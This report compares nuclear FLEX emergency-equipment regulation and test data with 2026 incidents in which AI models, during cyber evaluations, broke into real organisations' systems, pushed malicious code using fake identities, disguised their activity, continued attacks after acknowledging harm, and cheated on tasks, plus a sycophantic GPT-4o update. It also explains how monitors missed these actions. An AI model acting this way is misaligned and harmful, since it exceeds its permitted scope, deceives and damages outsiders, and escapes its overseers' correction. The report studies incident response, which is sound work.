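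The NRC's task force judged in 2011 that American plants could safely keep running, but eight months later the commissioners found that the plants lacked something necessary for adequate protection. Both judgements can be right only if the minimum standard rises as regulators learn more and plants get time to meet it. The backfit rule allows the NRC to redefine what counts as adequate.

A cost-benefit case would have needed an estimate of how often the equipment would prevent a disaster. Suppose a severe accident would cost $200 billion, and the reforms cost $2.5 billion, undiscounted, across 100 reactors and 25 years. The reforms then pay for themselves if they cut each reactor's chance of such an accident by at least one in 200,000 a year. One engineer might estimate that a flood capable of disabling both the grid connection and the generators strikes a given plant once in 10,000 years,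 and that the portable equipment would save the plant half the time. The benefits would then be ten times the cost. If another engineer thought the flood came only once in a million years, the cost would be ten times the benefits. Nobody has 10,000 years of reliable flood records, so there is no easy way to settle which estimate is right.

The best reason for relying on adequate protection is that regulators can decide without waiting for a frequency that nobody can measure. But the commissioners had no formula for what was adequate, and a regulator that never weighs cost could keep adding precautions indefinitely. The standard also depends on who is voting, since a later majority can decide that the same plants already have enough protection.

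In 2015, the NRC's commissioners applied the ordinary test to a related staff proposal and rejected it. The proposal would have made severe accident guidelines compulsory. These tell a plant's crew what to do once the fuel has started to melt, and the industry had already adopted them voluntarily. The commissioners declined because calculations had shown that the requirement would reduce risk only slightly. Those calculations depended on estimates of how often fuel would melt. The NRC had not needed such estimates to justify its 2012 order.

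### What the commissioners removed in 2019

In December 2016 NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft of the permanent regulation that would replace the orders. The version the commissioners published in August 2019 was much narrower and had a far lower estimated cost.

| | December 2016 draft | August 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $128 million | $7.2 million |
| One-time cost per site | $1.7 million | $110,000 |
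| Yearly cost, all sites | $1.2 million | None stated |
| Present value at 7% | $141 million | $7.2 million |

Both estimates count only the cost of going beyond the 2012 orders, so neither includes the $1.9 billion. The $7.2 million is mostly the cost of having each operator read the new regulation, compare it with what the plant already does and correct the paperwork. Some of the drop may also be due to assessments that operators had finished by 2019.

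After Fukushima, operators recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards, and some were worse than the plant's design basis. The draft rule would have made operators account for these larger hazards in their coping strategies and modify the plant if necessary. The staff named this requirement as the main reason for the draft's cost. The commissioners removed it, so the final rule requires protection only against hazards as large as those in the design basis.

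They also removed most of the draft's rules on organisation. The draft would have required an "integrated response capability", meaning that the new strategies, the post-2001 guidelines and the existing emergency procedures had to work together. It also had supporting requirements for command and control, staffing, communications and drills. The 2019 text of the Code of Federal Regulations keeps the strategies, the equipment, the training, the pool gauges and the documentation of changes. Dropping the organisational rules probably saved little money, since operators were already doing much of this work under the orders or through voluntary schemes, but it made those practices easier to abandon later.

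The commissioners approved the narrower text by three votes to two. The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, held that the 2012 order had already secured adequate protection. They preferred to handle the new flood and earthquake estimates plant by plant, so that the NRC could order changes where a site needed them. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns wanted to keep the requirement. Baran objected that operators would have to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier, when scientists knew much less about floods and earthquakes.

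Some evidence supported the majority's view. The NRC had noted in 2016 that the flood assessments submitted so far had not significantly affected the coping strategies, so a general rule might have changed little at most plants. Much of the $128 million would also have paid for analysis. The NRC's own reviews accounted for $34 million of the total, and the staff listed earthquake studies among the largest costs to industry.

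But the draft would have added only about 7% to what the country had already spent, and it would have made the protection of that equipment enforceable everywhere. The staff had argued that even if the draft's extra requirements counted as backfits, they would be necessary for adequate protection. The dissenters had the stronger case on this point, because the pumps are meant for larger floods than those the rule requires operators to protect them against. The NRC can close that gap case by case at any given plant if it keeps checking and is willing to issue orders.

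### Sorting events by how often they start

The licensing rules that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would sort accidents mainly by the frequency of the initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. Draft guide DG-1454 would contain the numerical thresholds, and applicants could argue for a different approach without asking for an exemption. The new definitions would be compulsory for applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule takes effect.

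The NRC gives several reasons for the change. American regulations use the term "design basis event" to determine which equipment needs the strictest treatment, but their general definitions include no method for choosing the events. Applicants have instead taken them from a list in the agency's review manual, in a chapter that suits large water-cooled reactors. Designers of other reactors cannot easily tell which listed events apply to them, and may have to analyse very unlikely accidents. A clear threshold would make reviews quicker and more consistent.

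Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said more bluntly that he wanted to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), a report in the trade magazine POWER. The NRC expects the whole package of 17 sets of changes to save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The package would also let more plants scale their emergency planning to the risk they pose and give them more flexibility over exercises held before startup.

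Applicants would still have to deal with some events regardless of their calculated frequency. Existing regulations name the total loss of alternating current, a reactor that fails to shut down when it should, and the build-up of gases that can burn. Applicants would also still have to assume a large release of radioactive material from the fuel and show how well the plant would contain it.

Events not named in any regulation have no such protection. The NRC acknowledges that the new definition could exclude some of these events as "non-credible", but does not list them. Suppose an applicant calculates that two particular pipes will break simultaneously once in 100 million years. If that frequency is below the lowest threshold, the applicant can leave the double break out of the safety case. This would usually be sensible.

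The NRC built the list of named events from problems that had already come to light, so it will not include an accident of a kind that nobody has yet seen. Whether anyone studies such an accident may depend only on its estimated frequency.

The NRC's measure is the frequency of the initiating event. Estimating the frequency of the whole chain of failures would give the regulator more information, but it usually requires a full risk assessment, which the NRC did not want to impose on every applicant. Its approach is cautious when the trigger is common. If the grid fails once in 20 years, the event stays within the design basis, however unlikely the generators are to fail as well. The approach works less well for a rare flood that would disable everything at once, because the flood's frequency does not show whether anything at the plant could stop it from becoming a disaster. The draft guide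 also includes some qualitative criteria, which may catch cases like this.

According to POWER, Nieh told reporters in July that the commissioners might review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, which could be later than the December date the NRC gave in August. The rule was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order. That rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors.

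## How well has the nuclear emergency equipment performed?

In routine tests, American nuclear plants' portable diesel pumps fail to start about once in 30 attempts, and their portable diesel generators about once in 23. Permanently installed machines fail far less often. The industry has rehearsed deliveries from its depots, but much of the work was simulated. NRC analysts calculate that FLEX could roughly halve one part of a plant's risk. But the whole plan has not been tested in an emergency, because no American plant has yet suffered the long, total loss of power that FLEX is meant for.

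### Test results

The fullest test figures come from *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), a report for the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body. It covers 99 plants, from the time each adopted FLEX until about 2019. Staff start each machine at regular intervals, such as every six months, and usually run it for about half an hour. The plants reported 794 problems, and Degonish counted 192 of them as failures. The rest included small oil leaks, duplicate reports and faults in connected equipment.

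Degonish classed a machine that never reached steady running as a failure to start, and one that reached it and then stopped as a failure to run. The table compares the rates of both kinds of failure with those for installed machines, which come from *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020), an Idaho National Laboratory review for the NRC.

| Portable equipment | Machines | Starts | Hours run | Failure to start (installed) | Failures per 100 hours (installed) |
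|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 180 | 1,549 | 937 | 4.4% (0.29%) | 1.0 (0.15) |
| Gas-turbine generators | 20 | 226 | 134 | 3.3% (5.1%) | 1.9 (0.85) |
| Diesel-driven pumps | 256 | 2,236 | 1,065 | 3.4% (0.22%) | 1.6 (0.10) |
| Motor-driven pumps | 76 | 475 | 224 | 0.7% (0.07%) | 1.6 (0.01) |
| Air compressors, mostly diesel | 54 | 263 | 160 | 2.5% (0.82%) | 2.8 (0.02) |

Portable diesel pumps and generators were about 15 times as likely to fail to start as installed ones. Only the portable gas-turbine generators started more reliably than their installed counterparts, and there were just 20 of them.

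The comparison makes the portable machines look a little worse than they are. A flat starter battery counts as a failure of a portable generator, but the statistics for installed generators exclude starter batteries. Degonish also counted faults that a crew could have fixed within 15 minutes by following a written procedure. Much of the equipment was new, so some of the failures may be early defects that will not recur.

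The rates of failure while running are harder to interpret. At 1.6 failures per 100 hours, a portable diesel pump that starts has about a 69% chance of running for a full day without failing, compared with 98% for an installed pump. But this extrapolates from half-hour tests, and nobody knows whether the rate stays constant for 24 hours. If the pump failed, a crew might repair it or switch to the spare.

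Most of the generator tests ran without an electrical load. The NRC's auditors pointed out that such tests may miss faults in the cooling system or the engine controls. Degonish replied that at most one recorded failure looked like a generator failing as it took on its load. This is weak reassurance, because that kind of failure would rarely show up when most tests apply no load.

### What the audit changed

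The figures looked worse after the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory audited a draft of the owners' group report in the spring of 2020. The audit found that the draft might count some tests twice. For example, one run can satisfy both a monthly and an annual test requirement, but it is only one start. The draft also included records from before plants had officially put FLEX into effect, when staff may have reported failures less consistently.

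The owners' group corrected both problems, which left less data. The draft had 2,549 starts and 4,270 running hours for diesel generators, while the final version had 1,549 starts and 937 hours. Failures fell proportionally less, from 70 to 67 for starting and from 13 to 9 for running, so the raw rate of running failures tripled.

The analysts had too little test data for 11 of the draft's 32 failure rates, so they drew on the record of installed equipment. They assumed that portable equipment would fail four times as often, then adjusted this starting estimate using the test results. Gentillon and colleagues found no verifiable justification for the factor of four. They also found that the analysts had made an arithmetic error and had used the same test results both to tune the starting estimate and to update it. They judged the 11 rates deficient for use in risk assessments.

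The owners' group dropped the method and merged 16 categories of equipment into five, so that each had enough data of its own. The merger hides some differences. High-pressure diesel pumps of the main design failed to start in 11 of 134 attempts, or about 8%, while the medium-pressure version failed in 2%. A plant that depends on a high-pressure pump would therefore underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

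The audit also affects how to read an earlier comparison in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* (Montecalvo, 2020), which reported that portable diesel generators were three times as likely as installed ones to fail to start. That matches the draft's figure for the high-voltage generators, of which there were only nine. In the final figures for all 180 generators, the multiple is 15.

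After the audit, the final report still has no estimate of how often a machine is out of service for maintenance when a plant needs it, or of how often one cause disables several machines together.

### Two pumps with a shared fault

The second gap matters because plants rely on spares. Suppose a plant needs one of its two portable diesel pumps to start, and each fails to start 3.4% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.034 × 0.034, or about 1 in 900.

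Suppose a tenth of the failures come from something the pumps share, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake the same mechanic made on both. The chance that a shared fault stops both pumps is 0.1 × 0.034, or 0.0034. The chance that separate faults stop both is (0.9 × 0.034)², or about 0.0009. The total is 0.0043, so the plant is left with no pump about once in 230 emergencies, almost four times as often as it would be if all the failures were separate.

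Even with a third identical pump, the shared fault means that all three would fail in about one in 290 emergencies, compared with about one in 25,000 if the failures were independent. A plant with two such pumps would gain more from buying a different make, or from keeping one pump in another building with its own fuel, than from adding a third identical pump.

The 10% share is only an illustration. In a flood that reached the storage building, it would be close to 100%. The test records give some evidence that conditions at particular plants matter. At one site, generators failed to start in 8 of 28 attempts, while at another they started 104 times without a failure. A standard statistical test suggested that failure rates differed between sites, but there were too few failures at each site for the test to be reliable. A second test found that a single rate fitted the data reasonably well,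 so Degonish used one rate for all sites.

### The delivery trials

In July 2014 the industry ran two trials of its depots, one by road from Memphis to the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and one by air from Phoenix to the Surry plant in Virginia. The NRC announced that both deliveries had met the 24-hour target. They did, but the exercises, as the organisers designed them, left out much of the physical work.

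The NRC's *Plan to Audit the Regional Response Center Proof of Concept Demonstration* (2014) scheduled the Three Mile Island exercise from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m., with 24 hours of events compressed into those five. The depot in Memphis is roughly 900 miles from the plant by road, so trucks could not have driven the whole way in five hours. The plan called for participants to simulate the freight company's arrival at the depot, the unloading at the plant and the first operation of the equipment. Some staff were to be in position beforehand.

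The Three Mile Island trial was a better test of communication. The plant had to request equipment through a 24-hour contact line. The depot and a separate control centre in Virginia then had an hour to get staff into place. State police were to escort the trucks from the Pennsylvania border to an airport used as a staging area, and local officials had to work out which roads were passable.

These tasks exposed some problems. Davis (2014), the NRC official in charge of the post-Fukushima work, reports in *Making Sure SAFER Resources Are Ready To Go* that it was not clear who would unload the equipment or where its first tank of fuel would come from. Either problem could have left a working generator idle. SAFER, the industry group that runs the depots, added details to its plans and improved its training.

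Davis describes the Surry airlift as simulated. The NRC later obtained more details about how SAFER would find helicopters if the roads around a plant were impassable. In a separate test at Memphis, staff packed equipment to fit the freight company's aircraft, and the resulting delivery schedule was a few minutes longer than the industry had expected. NRC staff concluded that the depots and their procedures would let plants comply with the last phase of the 2012 order.

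The conclusion is reasonable for compliance, but the trials provide little evidence about whether a delivery would succeed after a major earthquake. Three Mile Island's staff knew the date in advance, the roads were intact and nobody had to connect a pump from Memphis to a damaged plant. A harder trial would start at night without warning, send real equipment the whole distance and pump water through it.

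### The work that crews do by hand

Even when the portable machines are delivered perfectly, the crew still has to set them up, recognise that power will not return soon, and disconnect less important equipment to save the batteries. Human reliability analysts estimate how often people will fail at tasks like these, given the time available, the instructions and the conditions.

In *Applying HRA to FLEX*, Cooper and Franklin (2020) report a study they organised for the NRC with six analysts from the agency and industry. Team members visited two plants, and FLEX specialists helped write three scenarios. The first was an earthquake. In the second, a plant lost all the pumps that supply its steam generators on an otherwise normal day. In the third, a plant lost all power while one of its emergency generators was out for long maintenance and a portable one was ready in its place.

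The analysts judged their estimates of human error credible, and estimates for the same action generally agreed to within a factor of ten, with a few outliers. That is fairly good agreement for this field, but one analyst might still expect a crew to fail once in 100 attempts and another once in 10. There were no real deployments to check the estimates against, so the agreement doesn't show that they are right.

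Cooper and Franklin also found that a plant's own timing data can be misleading. Plants had timed their crews to show that the crews could carry out the strategies, often for an emergency affecting every reactor on the site. A risk analyst usually studies one reactor and needs to know whether the crew will finish before its fuel is damaged, and the crew may have much less time to do that. In some cases nobody had calculated how long the crew would have. For example, the crew would have longer if the installed pumps ran for an hour before failing than if the pumps failed at once, but analysts could not say how much longer.

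The equipment's success also depends on clear instructions. Cooper and Franklin say that when plants use FLEX equipment in accidents it was not designed for, analysts should not assume success unless the emergency procedures give strong and unambiguous directions to deploy it. A crew under pressure may never use a pump that the procedure mentions only as an option.

### How much FLEX lowers the calculated risk

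The NRC calls its large study of a two-reactor plant a Level 3 assessment because it follows accidents from the first equipment failure to their effects on public health. One draft volume, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), compares the plant as it was in 2012 with the same plant after FLEX. It covers one reactor during shutdown, and only accidents that begin with events such as equipment faults, operator errors or a loss of outside power.

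The calculated frequency of damage to the reactor's fuel fell by 49%, from 13 in a million per year to 6.3 in a million. The frequency of a large early release of radioactive material fell by 60%. Almost all the improvement came in accidents that begin with a loss of outside power. FLEX made little difference to other accidents, such as those in which operators drain too much water from the reactor before refuelling.

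These results depend heavily on the assumption that FLEX has a 30% chance of failing. Wood and colleagues set that number by expert judgement rather than by combining separate estimates for pumps, hoses and people. They also assumed that if FLEX failed, there was a 30% chance that the crew could not keep a steam-driven pump running without electricity. When the plant's condition allows both methods, the fuel is in danger only if both fail, and the chance of that is 9%. Otherwise the crew has only FLEX, and the chance of failure is 30%.

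The analysts then changed the assumptions to see how much they mattered.

| Assumed chance of failure, for FLEX and for the steam-driven pump | Fall in fuel-damage frequency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 0% | 66% |

FLEX would be worth having even if it worked only half the time, though even perfect equipment would leave a third of the calculated risk. This is a good argument against dismissing FLEX just because its pumps are less reliable than installed ones. The 30% figure already allows for far more than a single pump failing to start.

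But the calculation leaves out earthquakes, floods and storms, which are the main reason for having FLEX. These events could make FLEX more valuable, because they are more likely to disable a plant's normal power supplies, but they could also make it less likely to work, because the crew would have to cross the damaged site. Another volume of the study covers earthquakes and high winds while the reactor is running. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the NRC recalculated that volume's results to reflect both FLEX and newer seals on the reactor's coolant pumps. Both reduce the risk, so the new results don't show the effect of FLEX alone.

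### Real emergencies

Degonish states that the equipment in the owners' group data had run only for testing and maintenance. Some plants may have since used a portable pump or generator for a smaller problem. No plant has had to rely on FLEX in the kind of accident the 2012 order describes.

The closest American event was probably at Duane Arnold, a single-reactor plant in Iowa, in August 2020. A violent windstorm cut off all outside power, but the plant's permanent diesel generators started and ran until outside power returned the next day. The NRC later estimated that such an event had a little under a one in 1,000 chance of leading to fuel damage. In autumn 2025, the Zaporizhzhia plant in occupied Ukraine went about a month without outside power, and its permanent diesel generators kept the cooling systems running. Its six reactors had been shut down for years, so they needed relatively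 little cooling.

These events show that long losses of outside power happen, and that well-maintained installed generators can handle them. They provide almost no evidence about how well FLEX works, because it would mainly have been needed if those generators had failed.

Plant owners have also found more routine uses for the equipment. Some have asked the NRC to let them count on a portable generator while an installed one is out for maintenance, as in Cooper and Franklin's third scenario. That would give crews more practice with the portable generator. But if the owner then keeps the installed generator out of service longer, the plant has less equipment in reserve for emergencies that nobody predicted.

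### The Union of Concerned Scientists' objections

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American nonprofit that has long pressed for stricter nuclear safety rules, thinks the FLEX requirements are too weak. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at UCS, has criticised the industry's use of commercial equipment that does not have to meet the standards for a plant's permanent safety systems. He has also questioned how much the plan depends on people working by hand in what could be terrible conditions, and accused the commissioners of disregarding the lessons of Fukushima when they left the latest flood and earthquake estimates out of the permanent rule.

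The NRC accepted commercial equipment on the understanding that plants would test it regularly, keep a spare set and be able to draw on the depots. The industry argues that portable equipment is valuable because it is simple, varied and movable. The commission's majority preferred to deal with floods and earthquakes separately for each plant.

The test results support UCS's concern about quality, since the portable diesel machines fail to start far more often than installed ones. Spares are a reasonable remedy as long as the failures are mostly independent, but they don't resolve the objection about floods, because water that gets into a storage building can ruin a pump and its spare together. The plant would then have to rely on whatever installed equipment still worked to cool its fuel until pumps arrived from a depot.

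## What have AI incidents outside the tested scenarios shown about response?

In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI models had broken into real computer systems, or tried to, during tests that should not have affected anyone else. Anthropic took months to notice, while a British government institute took about three days. Both stopped the tests on the day they found out. A year earlier, OpenAI had released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and withdrawn it four days later. In these cases people acted quickly once they knew something was wrong, but they had not learned of it from the evaluations.

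### Claude's intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measures the hacking skill of its Claude models by asking them to find a piece of data hidden on a practice network. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Without the filters, safety depended almost entirely on the network being isolated from the internet.

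Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three of the models did. Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's own defences removed the software within about an hour. Mythos 5 then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after it identified the target as real.

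Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this at the time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the intrusions either.

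The search covered 141,006 test runs, but it missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, describes a much wider search that followed. It covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four.

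Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated. By September Anthropic thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

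The repairs depended on this diagnosis, though the decision to stop the tests did not. If an open connection had been the only problem, closing it would have been enough. A reckless model also needs different training, as well as monitoring that works even when a connection has been left open.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by the end of August. The company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also paused some of the riskier training exercises for several weeks. Organisations that test unreleased models without the usual filters must now check that the network is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch,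 and monitor each run as it happens.

Many of these precautions are ordinary security practice. Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But it concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that other companies ran.

### The UK institute's test

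The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July, but it had opened the internet connection on purpose so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its staff had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models. In its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI acknowledged that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

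AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The activity had been going on since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it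 had contacted.

AISI promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and better-designed tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it made these changes. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the changes were in place and most testing could resume. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, though Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes it as standard at the time of the incident.

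The pause lasted about two months. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in early September, Anthropic for the first time released a new model without sending it to AISI. It is unclear whether the pause had anything to do with this. But a testing body that stops work after an accident cannot check the models that companies release in the meantime, so it needs a way to keep its safer tests going.

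AISI's researchers later replayed the attack in a simulation to see what would have made the model stop (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when it answered a direct question by saying that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

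Six of the seven models tested often showed the same mismatch between their answers and their actions. These were simulations, and an order from a user might work better than a line in a summary. Even so, responders should not treat a model's reassuring answer as evidence that it has stopped, or rely on a written instruction when they can cut the model's connection.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents soon afterwards. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Including Meta and Google, five organisations had disclosed such incidents in about two months, so the problem affected more than one developer's models.

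### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's case is different because the model was already in public use. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and could encourage a user's anger or reinforce doubts and impulsive plans.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), OpenAI mainly blamed its reliance on short-term feedback from users. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), it disclosed that the model had done well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were favourable. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time,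 but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it.

OpenAI wrongly assumed that good scores and satisfied users meant a good model. User approval is a poor check on flattery because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Both the training and the user trial may therefore have rewarded flattery.

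OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because replacing a model at this scale takes time even when an older version is ready. Afterwards it said it would test for sycophancy before a release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the scores were good, and give more weight to testers who sense a problem they cannot measure.

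### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Harmful behaviour began | Someone noticed | What alerted them | Time from noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Assembling records for METR | Run already over |
| Three other Claude models | April 2026 at the earliest | 23 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | Same day, for all cyber evaluations |
| AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | A general network alert | About an hour |
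| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | User feedback and early usage | Partial fix that night, full withdrawal in about two days |

In Anthropic's and AISI's cases, people took much longer to notice the problem than to stop it. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking every few hours might have interrupted most of them. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

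OpenAI's decision to publish may have done more than any monitor to expose Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had held the relevant records for months, and it found three of the four cases within a day once it had a reason to look. It then discovered the gap in its first search while preparing to share records with METR, before METR had begun its own investigation.

Better monitoring would have helped, depending on the kind. Anthropic ran its monitors over the old transcripts to see which would have caught the first three incidents. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three, and its new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the actions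 and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss an incident. The same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A responder therefore needs to see a run both with and without the model's reasoning. Anthropic already understood the incidents used in these tests, so the monitors may do worse with a new one.

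### Known dangers and broken assumptions

None of these dangers was wholly new. Developers already had cyberattack on their lists of dangers, and Anthropic had noted in its system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's pre-release testing, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the card's summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. AISI also had a warning from its own tests, in which all five models cheated on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reported this finding in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* on 22 July, three days before AISI's incident began.

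Anthropic's case was mainly a listed danger that became real because an assumption was false. The company knew that a model without filters could attack computers, and it relied on a sealed network to make that harmless. AISI's case was closer to a discounted danger, because the institute knew the connection was open but had judged the risk acceptable with weaker models in mind. OpenAI's staff had recognised the risk of flattery but had not tested for it.

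Almost any accident looks familiar if the description is vague enough, and "the model may act recklessly" would cover most of them. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI did not anticipate how far the models would go. The nearest thing in these cases to a danger nobody had listed is probably what happened in AISI's test, where one model left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later runs found and reused its accounts.

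The missing test was not hard to write once somebody knew what to look for. Anthropic later simulated the impossible exercise, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third of runs. The exact rates depend on the set-up, which is designed to provoke bad behaviour, but a rate as high as 82% would have been hard to overlook before release.

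Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that dropping the exercises was a mistake. As with the GPT-4o update, staff had seen a weak sign of trouble before release but gave more weight to usefulness.

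### How much harm the response prevented

Anthropic responded too late to interrupt the intrusions it found. The registry removed Mythos 5's software, and the research model stopped by itself. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most replays from earlier points in the run. Anthropic could still tell the victims, who could then replace stolen passwords and look for damage, and it could stop the tests to prevent further intrusions.

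AISI's response probably prevented further steps in the attack, because it was still under way. After people challenged the code in public, the model had edited its earlier activity to look harmless and had considered starting again under a new identity. But the attempt had failed so far because of people outside AISI. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

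OpenAI's response shortened the public's exposure from what could have been weeks to about four days. We don't know how much harm that avoided, because nobody has measured how many people acted on bad advice in those days. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions users had already made.

The harm in the cyber cases also stayed small partly because the models were pursuing one narrow task. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had other goals or tried to hide their actions. A model that wanted to stay undetected could have done more harm during the several months when nobody was looking.

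### Limits of the evidence

These cases cannot show how often such failures happen. In AISI's test, 8% of runs involved harmful action against outsiders, compared with six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, in Anthropic's first search. This nearly 2,000-fold gap doesn't measure how dangerous the models were relative to each other, because AISI ran one difficult challenge with the internet open, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments had no connection.

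These incidents are also ones that somebody detected and decided to publish. An organisation that kept poor records might have had worse incidents and found none of them. The organisations wrote their own accounts, and the early versions were incomplete. In its July account, Anthropic left out the January incident, which it had not yet found, and treated the models' stated beliefs too generously. OpenAI did not mention the testers' doubts in its first account. METR's investigation should be a useful check, because Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

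The quick stops are weak evidence about harder emergencies. AISI needed only an hour because the runs were on its own machines and it could end them without disrupting anyone else's work. Hospitals or banks that relied on the same model would have objected to losing it, and nobody could have recalled a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

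## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Nuclear operators assume that the damage has already happened and then identify what must keep working. AI developers could likewise assume that the newest model cannot be trusted and that the monitoring may be wrong. The comparison is weaker on how an emergency would unfold, because software copies itself easily, may react to the people trying to stop it, and can fail for thousands of customers at once.

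### An assumed damaged state for AI

Planners could begin an AI emergency plan by stating the damage they assume: "The newest model may be taking harmful actions, its account of what it is doing may be false, and our monitoring may have missed it." They don't have to specify the cause, which could be a flaw in training, a thief with a stolen password, or a new tool a customer connected last week.

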